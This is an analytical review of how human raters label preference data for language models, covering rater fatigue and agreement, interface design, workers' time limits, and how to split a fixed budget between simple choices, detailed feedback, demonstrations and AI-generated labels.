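The plain choice found significant differences between more pairs of systems than either form of error marking, so the results only partly support Song and colleagues' conclusion that it has limited ability to detect subtle differences. Those findings aren't necessarily correct, but the plain choice certainly detected some small differences. It also cost about a third less than MQM by their estimate. The error marks added little for a developer who only wants to know which system is better.

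### Asking smaller questions

More questions can make raters more consistent if each question is easier. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied how people judge whether a long summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports its claims. Its survey of 162 papers on long summaries found that 73% had no human evaluation of model-written summaries, while others had problems such as low agreement between raters. When raters judged small units such as clauses instead of larger stretches of text, the standard deviation between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 in one comparison.

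A rater who works clause by clause through "They all walked on it, and they brought some rocks home" has to check two claims and finds that one is false. A rater who gives a single score for faithfulness has to find the same mistake and then decide whether to deduct ten points or forty. Raters could differ widely on the deduction even if they all found the mistake.

Part of the drop in spread may come from averaging, because an average of many small judgments varies less than a single impression. If nearly every clause is faithful, all the averages will also be close to 100. A smaller spread is useful only if better and worse summaries still receive different scores.

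*LongEval* also aims to reduce raters' workload. Small units help because raters can judge a random sample of them. Suppose 36 of the 40 clauses in a summary are faithful. A random sample of 20 would estimate the 90% score with a standard error of about five percentage points. That may be accurate enough for comparing systems, but the sample would miss any particular false clause half the time. Raters would still need to know the source, so halving the number of judgments would not halve the time.

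Extra detail therefore seems to help when each question is easier than the one it replaces, as with clauses, or when answering makes raters look for evidence they need anyway, as when they mark errors before giving a score. Detail does harm when raters can't answer the same way twice, or when it takes effort away from the judgment the developer needs. For example, once a rater has found an error, deciding whether it belongs under "terminology" or "style" does little to show how bad the translation is.

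Feedback on a detail can be useful even when raters agree poorly about it. CH-Wang and colleagues got useful rewrites from marks on which raters showed negligible agreement. But a developer who has raters judge some items twice should compare the two sets of judgments separately for each part of the form, because an average over the whole form could hide a question that raters answer almost at random.

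### Fatigue and satisficing

Raters who can do a task well ten times may not do it well after five hundred, because fatigue makes them less careful as the work goes on. They may also satisfice, which means giving a merely acceptable answer to save effort. Even rested raters may do this if the task is dull or their pay depends on speed. Raters who satisfice might pick the longer answer, stay near the middle of a scale or repeat the previous label.

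The usual signs in the data that a task asks too much of raters are faster answers, long runs of the same label and falling agreement. Each of these can have other causes. For example, Kocmi and colleagues attribute a speed-up of about 0.2 seconds with every passage in their experiment to raters learning the task.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for all three signs in one project. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured by a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64,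 came between the fourth and fifth batches.

The students also sped up, with the median time between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. But speed didn't predict agreement. They sped up most early on, while agreement was still high, and they worked equally fast on the tweets they agreed about and the ones they disputed. A rule that discards fast answers would therefore have been as likely to remove good labels as bad ones.

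The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clear for two of the students and weak for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a sign of "autopilot" labelling. How much that proves depends on how long the runs would be if everyone worked carefully. When tweets come in random order, the expected average is

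average run = 1 / (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)),

where each p is the share of one label. The final dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives 1.6. The late runs are thus only a little longer than chance would produce, and the early ones a little shorter. A change in the mix of tweets could have a similar effect, because 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would give 1.85. The stronger evidence is that runs of five or more labels became more common for the same two students from the fifth batch onwards, just when agreement fell.

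The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and apply the same standard to doubtful cases. The long gaps came mostly in the later batches, near the students' deadlines and exams, so fatigue or distraction may partly explain the lower agreement. The students couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but those who labelled the same tweet within a minute may well have been in the same room. If they talked, agreement would rise without the labels becoming more accurate.

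Harder tweets probably don't explain the decline, since agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly it was in Setswana. The study had only three raters, so it can't show how common such declines are. But it does show that a single figure for a whole project can hide one. Overall kappa was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent, even though agreement was much lower in the final batch.

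### What raters read before they choose

A rater who only has to choose between two answers can save effort by stopping reading early, and the label won't show it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic. Participants uncovered the blurred text by moving the mouse over the words. Three people judged each pair, and each person judged ten pairs.

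Participants skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in answers they rejected, where they skipped about 22 words on average, compared with 16 in chosen ones. This often makes sense, because a rater who has found a serious fault doesn't need to read the rest. But raters could miss a false claim in the last paragraph of an otherwise good answer. The researchers suggest asking a question about the later part of each answer to encourage raters to finish reading. Raters who have to mark errors throughout an answer can't stop early without leaving the task unfinished, an advantage that agreement figures don't measure.

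People re-read something in 54% of trials, most often the answer they then chose. This re-reading was more common among people who agreed with one another. Those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. The share of words people read was unrelated to whether they agreed.

These results don't show that re-reading improves judgment. A close pair could cause both slow reading and disagreement, and a person who returns to the chosen answer may already be confident. The difference in speed is only 7%, and the mouse slowed everyone down. De Langis and colleagues suggest that records of reading can help identify uncertain raters. Such records seem reasonable for finding pairs that need another opinion, but they seem a weak reason to reject anyone's work. Each person judged only ten pairs, so the experiment also provides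 no evidence about fatigue.

### Choices in the interface

The layout of a task can add burden or bias even when the question stays the same. Presentation order is the easiest problem to deal with. De Langis and colleagues randomly placed the two answers on the left or right and found no preference for either side. Earlier work on scores did find order effects, and random placement takes no extra effort, so there is little reason not to use it.

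Whether to let raters declare a tie is a harder choice. Song and colleagues' raters called more passages equal when they chose directly than when a formula derived the result from their marks. Some of those ties probably reflected the raters' judgment better than the formula's result, which a single minor error can decide. But a tie is the easiest answer for a tired rater to give. A developer who allows ties can check whether a rater chooses them more often as a session goes on.

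A useful tool can make a rating task worse if it comes with more work. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested a new interface with six trained raters at Google. In the old interface, raters picked the best of five summaries. In the new one, they could click on a word to highlight it everywhere in the article and the summaries, and they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked. Agreement on the best summary, measured by average kappa, was 0.59 with the old interface and 0.46 with the new one, which also took longer.

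The tool and the ranking were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which lowered agreement. The raters had also used the old interface for six months, and kappa had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 items with the new one. All six raters said highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues note that employees may feel obliged to praise a new tool, so records of what raters do are a better guide than their opinions. For instance, how often raters changed their first choice was related to how well they agreed, so a developer could use such changes to find difficult items.

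Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports, by contrast, that a more detailed format took raters less time. Raters set two sliders for each answer, one for how much they supported it and one for how much they opposed it, and the software treated the remainder as uncertainty. This took 38.1 seconds per pair on average, compared with 45.2 for a plain choice and 52.8 for a five-point scale. It is surprising that setting four sliders took less time than making one choice. Du argues that people save effort when they can express doubt instead of forcing a decision.

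That could be true, but the evidence is weak. Each format had a separate group of only five raters, so a few quick workers in one group could account for the difference. Agreement was also higher with sliders, at 0.79 against 0.67 for choices, but the formula Du gives for sliders can't fall below 0.5 even if raters disagree completely. If Du used that formula, the two figures aren't comparable.

Du also reports that quality declined more slowly with sliders over a long session, but doesn't vary the session length. None of these experiments changed only the number of questions on a screen, either. Developers choosing a session length or a number of questions per screen will learn more from a trial with their own raters that repeats some items from the first hour in the last hour.

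### Time limits and unclear instructions

Raters in experiments usually have as long as they need, but raters doing commercial work may not. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so the results are best read as testimony, not as estimates for the whole workforce.

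About 69% of those surveyed had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said the time was often too short to do the work accurately. A third skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that supplies training data, described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. A worker at Telus, another supplier, reported that they might get five minutes to check a video lasting up to three hours, with no pay for extra time. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a careful rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task earns $7.50 an hour, which makes satisficing the sensible choice.

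Workers also commonly complained about instructions. Only 14% said the standards for judging their work were completely clear, and at least several times a week, 46% received tasks they lacked training for. One fact-checker said the instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. This is one person's impression, but it fits the evidence that raters agree poorly when nobody tells them how to handle doubtful cases. Some workers were also frustrated that they couldn't give more nuanced feedback, so experts can have too little time even on a form that is too simple for their expertise.

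In 2026 the news site bianet published a similar account from an anonymous communications specialist who had trained models for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Guidelines kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. She left after a little over two months.

Gooding and colleagues paid their raters by the day, regardless of output, to encourage careful judgments. This removes the penalty for taking longer over a hard item, but it makes the cost of each judgment less predictable. Time limits also make burden harder to measure accurately. If pay stops at five minutes, most recorded times will be under five minutes, however long the task takes to do properly.

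## With a fixed budget, is it better to collect many simple labels or fewer detailed ones?

A developer with 1,000 hours of rater time has 3.6 million seconds. The table shows how many labels raters could produce in that time, based on average times from two studies covered earlier, one in which raters marked passages in long answers and one in which raters at Amazon explained their choices aloud.

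| Task | Time per task | Tasks in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two long answers | 419 s | 8,590 |
| The same, with marked passages and reasons | 455 s | 7,910 |
| Choice between two replies | 57.4 s | 62,700 |
| The same, with a spoken explanation | 332.7 s | 10,800 |

On a fixed budget, a developer collects 8% fewer choices if raters also mark passages, and 83% fewer if they also explain their choices aloud. Comparisons make sense only within a single study, because the raters who marked passages also had to read a source document and two long answers.

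Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each task improves the trained model. If v is that value and t is the time per task, then H hours of work are worth (H / t) × v. Detailed tasks are the better purchase if

v(detailed) / v(simple) > t(detailed) / t(simple).

Collecting more detail is worthwhile if it raises the value of a task by a larger factor than it raises the time. Marking passages needs to make a task only 1.09 times as valuable, but spoken explanations need to make it 5.8 times as valuable. The 1.09 threshold relies on a doubtful estimate that marking takes 36 seconds. If it took three minutes, the threshold would be 1.43.

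The number of hours cancels out of the rule, so the size of the budget doesn't matter as long as a detailed task stays worth the same number of simple ones. Each new label usually adds less than the one before. If a detailed task teaches the same things as several simple ones, the value of both falls at the same rate and the rule still holds. But if the model has learned all it can from simple choices and still writes false sentences that raters had no way to mark, detailed tasks can be a better use of the budget even when they take far longer.

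### Measuring the value of a task

Most of the extra training pairs that came from marking passages added little to the trained model, so counting labels is a poor way to measure v.

A better method is to train models on increasing numbers of simple labels and see how many are needed to match a model trained on the detailed ones. The experiment with highlighted film reviews allows a rough version of this comparison, in which one highlighted review was worth a little more than two plain ones. By the break-even rule, highlighting was worth the extra time for the two raters whose time it less than doubled, doubtful for the one who took 2.4 times as long, and probably not worth it for the one who took 4.5 times as long.

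*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a similar measurement for labels that a program produces. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, on 500 preference labels and used it to label more pairs. With DPO, training on the probe's labels worked as well as training on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. The probe therefore made the 500 labels as useful as two to five times that number, however many labels it produced.

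The final test of the models also has to be neutral between the two kinds of label. If it favours the format used in training, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, it will distort the estimate of v.

### More raters or more pairs

Time spent on detailed feedback could instead go to other uses, such as getting a second or third rater's opinion on the same pair. The 8,590 choices in the table could cover 8,590 pairs once or 2,860 pairs three times. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an assumption behind most reward models, that one rater's label is a random draw from the opinions of the whole population. If that holds, single labels on many pairs are enough in principle, because the reward model averages over similar pairs as it trains.

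Suppose that each pair has one right answer and that raters find it 80% of the time, with independent errors. The majority verdict of three raters is then right 90% of the time. But three labels on one pair carry 0.59 bits of information, whereas three labels on three different pairs carry 0.83, so labeling new pairs is better by this measure. A developer who wants majority verdicts can get the same ones with fewer labels by calling a third rater only when the first two disagree, which would happen 32% of the time. That takes 2.32 labels per pair on average, so the same budget covers 3,700 pairs instead of 2,860.

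Developers still need repeated labels to measure agreement between raters and to build test sets, where each label must be trustworthy. Repeated labels also let developers discard disputed judgments. Doing so improved the best HelpSteer2 reward model, but the experiment didn't show whether spending the same hours on new pairs would have helped more.

A developer can get new pairs from new prompts, as Meta preferred to do for Llama 2, or choose more carefully which answers to existing prompts to compare. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts from the fact that generating extra answers is cheap while human labels are costly. A model can write 16 answers to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs, and the developer can then choose which pair to show a rater.

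Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated this decision at different budgets. They gave 100 items hidden true values and used a formula to decide the result of each comparison, with ties more likely between items of similar value. They then checked how closely each method's estimates matched the true values. The usual method compares random pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament and selects pairs by

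p × (1 − p),

where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins. An even match scores 0.25, and one with a 90% favourite scores 0.09.

Swiss InfoGain gave the best estimates over most of the range from 500 to 20,000 comparisons. It stopped after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it. With more than 15,000 comparisons, the best method was to compare every item with every other several times and count the wins. The paper also claims that Swiss InfoGain beat comparing every pair once, which takes 4,950 comparisons, with a ninth of the data, or about 550 comparisons. This doesn't fit the figure of 2,500, which is about half of 4,950.

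The simulation probably overstates the benefit for language models. Raters normally compare only a few answers to each prompt, and the reward model has to generalise to prompts it has never seen. Raters working in rounds also have to wait for a program to process each batch before they can start the next, whereas random pairs can be prepared in advance. Most importantly, every simulated comparison took the same effort, while a real rater may need much longer to decide a close one.

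### Informative pairs and hard pairs

A rule that favours even matches tends to pick the pairs that people find hardest. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot that can move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second and has to learn which speed its owner prefers. The question that rules out the most possibilities splits the range in half, by asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, but the owner can't see the difference, so the answer is useless.

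A learner may predict a 50% chance for two reasons. It may not know what the person wants, or it may know that the person has no clear preference. Bıyık and colleagues separate these by measuring

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the learner knew what the person wanted),

where H is entropy, as before. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when answering.

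For the baker's question about 350°F, suppose the learner thinks a rater is equally likely to put accuracy or friendliness first. Suppose also that, given the curt correct answer and the friendly wrong one, either kind of rater would choose accordingly 95% of the time. The learner's uncertainty about the choice is then 1 bit and the rater's is 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. For the choice between "177." and "177°C.", both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

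The researchers compared this method, information gain, with volume removal, a popular alternative that selects questions to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. They proved that two identical options make a perfect question under volume removal, because the person's choice between them is impossible to predict. In simulations of four robot tasks, information gain led to faster learning. The researchers then tested both methods on people, 15 with simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two tasks where they judged the resulting behaviour, they preferred what the robot had learned from those questions.

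These studies were small, and the learner had to estimate only a handful of preferences, such as how much speed matters. The advantage was also largest over a weak alternative method. Simulated users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to random questions. The method depends on an accurate model of how people make choices, which is harder to build for essays than for robot movements.

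Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based on, for example, the time it takes to answer. They prove that the learner should stop asking when every question's penalty exceeds its information gain, which applies the break-even rule to one question at a time. A developer could use the same idea for close pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, p × (1 − p) also measures how much one comparison reveals about the size of an unknown gap in reward. It is 0.25 for two equal answers and 0.16 when the better one wins 80% of the time. The close pair is therefore 1.56 times as informative, so it is a better use of time only if it takes less than 1.56 times as long to judge.

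Recent papers on language models reach different conclusions about which pairs to choose. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, on the grounds that they are the most informative. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and reports results at least as good as those of fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds little or no benefit from active selection over random pairs in a form of DPO where the model keeps writing new answers as it trains. That experiment tested one selection method on models with up to 7 billion parameters and used an automatic judge.

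The first two positions may partly reflect different aims. A near-tie helps to place two answers precisely on a scale, while a wide gap gives a language model a clear example of what to do and what to avoid. Raters also judge wide gaps quickly and reliably. Because the evidence is so divided, a developer should keep a random sample for comparison before relying on any selection rule.

### Written demonstrations or preferences

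The most detailed feedback a rater can give is a demonstration, a complete answer for the model to imitate. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines demonstrations with easy preference questions to train robots. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) asked how to divide a budget between demonstrations and preferences for language models. They trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and grade-school math, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. Each model learned first from demonstrations and then from preferences, using DPO. They varied the share of demonstrations and preferences in more than 1,000 training runs.

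With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixtures usually contained more preferences than demonstrations. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples that were one quarter demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 that were three quarters demonstrations.

Using no demonstrations worked badly, especially in math. The untrained model often gave an answer without any working, whereas the preferred answers in the training data showed their steps in a set format. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which made such a different style hard to teach. Spending less than 10% of the budget on initial demonstrations solved most of the problem and raised scores by 15 to 20% on tests such as GSM8K. Once the model had learned the format, preferences could improve the content of its answers.

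In these budgets, a demonstration initially cost the same as a preference. Raghavendra and colleagues then tried other prices for a demonstration, from ten times the cost of a preference to a fifth of it. In most cases, it was still best to start with some demonstrations and then spend more of the budget on preferences. Spending more on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences.

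The paper cites prices for human work of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference. The ratio between the two was higher in the Reddit experiment, where raters took 3.2 times as long to write a summary as to make a choice. At those speeds, 100 of the 1,000 hours would yield about 1,840 demonstrations and the other 900 about 52,700 choices. The results are less certain for people than for models, because GPT-4o wrote the training data for math and also judged the summaries and the helpfulness of answers.

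### Dividing the work between people and AI raters

A language model can now supply a simple preference for a few cents or less, so the cheapest labels don't have to come from people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large project that used both human raters and language models. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking them, mostly automatically. Fewer than 20 trained raters worked on the project over about nine months. They spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70.

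The work had two stages:

1. Raters checked a set of pairs, and the researchers tested the current reward model on them. For each pair the model got wrong, a program found up to eight similar unchecked pairs, and language models labelled these with the raters' judgments as examples. The cycle ran eight times.
2. The researchers trained a separate reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. Together with the best model from the first stage and the language models, it decided which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep.

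The paper says people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The real number may be much lower, since the paper also gives a pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in nine months.

Human checking made a large difference. After eight cycles, a reward model trained on pairs selected with human guidance averaged 79.0 across several benchmarks, while one trained on pairs selected by the models alone averaged 74.2. When the researchers also reversed the labels they judged wrong and returned those pairs to the training data, the scores were 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it. Language models stronger than those available in 2025 might narrow this gap.

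In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues varied how much help and checking went into each human judgment.

| What raters worked with | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with a guideline written for each item | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The full procedure improved the score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for plain judgments. If gains grew in proportion to the number of labels, careful checking would be the better use of a fixed budget even if each pair took almost eight times as long. That ratio is very uncertain, because 0.4 is smaller than the 0.6-point difference the researchers allowed between the sets of pairs they used. The paper also doesn't give a separate time for each procedure. In every case, though, the reward model trained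 on a simple choice, so the extra effort went into getting that choice right. This seems to have helped more than collecting a larger number of quick choices would have.

Other projects divide the labeling between people and AI models item by item. Miranda and colleagues' method, HyPER, predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses those predictions to send each comparison to a person or an AI model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that they tested HyPER on reward models and on choosing the best of several answers, but left open whether the benefit carries over to DPO or reinforcement learning. The paper's own method has people label a limited number of comparisons, uses a language model's estimated probabilities for the rest, and trains on both with DPO.

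*RLTHF* (2025) has a language model label everything first. A reward model trained on those labels then helps find the pairs the language model probably got wrong, and people label only those. The paper claims that this method matches the quality of fully human labelling while saving most of the human effort.

If models handle the easy items, raters will see a larger share of difficult ones, which take longer to read and check. Each human judgment can also influence many automatic labels, so an error does more harm and careful work matters more. Both effects favour spending more time per task, but not necessarily using a more detailed form, since the raters in *RLTHF* and Skywork mainly supplied choices. Detailed feedback is easier to justify when a model can reuse it many times, as with rubrics.

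Sending people only the hard items is also risky, because some are hard for everyone. The Skywork raters prioritized pairs with a clear, factual difference and discarded those they couldn't decide. This saved time and made the labels more consistent, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed guidelines may miss the preferences of minorities.

They also give a formula for planning such a project:

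total cost = price of a human label × number of human labels + price of a guided AI label × number of those + price of an automatic check × number of those.

In one example with a budget of $50,000, human labels cost $0.50 each, guided AI labels $0.05 and automatic checks $0.01. The plan is to spend $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided AI labels plus several million automatic checks. This exceeds the budget, because the guided labels would use all of the remaining $25,000. Cutting them to 200,000 would leave enough for 1.5 million automatic checks.

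### The price of an hour

The survey of data workers in the United States found a median wage of $15 an hour, so 1,000 hours would cost $15,000 in wages. If the work needs a specialist at $150 an hour, the same money buys only 100 hours, enough for about 860 choices between long answers instead of 8,590.

If the same person would do either task, the hourly rate cancels out of the break-even rule. The rate matters when a task has other costs. Suppose turning marked passages into revised answers takes $1 of computing per task. At $15 an hour, a choice costs $1.75 and a choice with marks costs $2.90, so the marks have to make the task 1.66 times as valuable to break even. At $150 an hour, the costs are $17.46 and $19.96, and the threshold falls to 1.14. The more raters are paid, the more worthwhile it is to collect detail that takes them little extra time but costs money to process.

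The opposite applies if an ordinary rater can choose between two replies but only a specialist can explain the choice. The wage ratio then multiplies the time ratio, and the threshold for spoken explanations rises from 5.8 to 58. The effect was smaller in Kocmi and colleagues' translation experiment, where slower work and higher wages together made the full error form nearly three times as expensive as the shorter one.

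A high wage also strengthens the case for AI labels. A five-minute check by a specialist paid $150 an hour costs $12.50, enough for 250 guided AI labels at Skywork's assumed price, whereas the most Skywork paid for a human check would buy only 14. With about 860 examples, the developer is in the low range where Raghavendra and colleagues found demonstrations best. But if a specialist needs an hour to write a good answer, 100 hours would produce only 100 demonstrations, far fewer than assumed in the equal-cost comparison.
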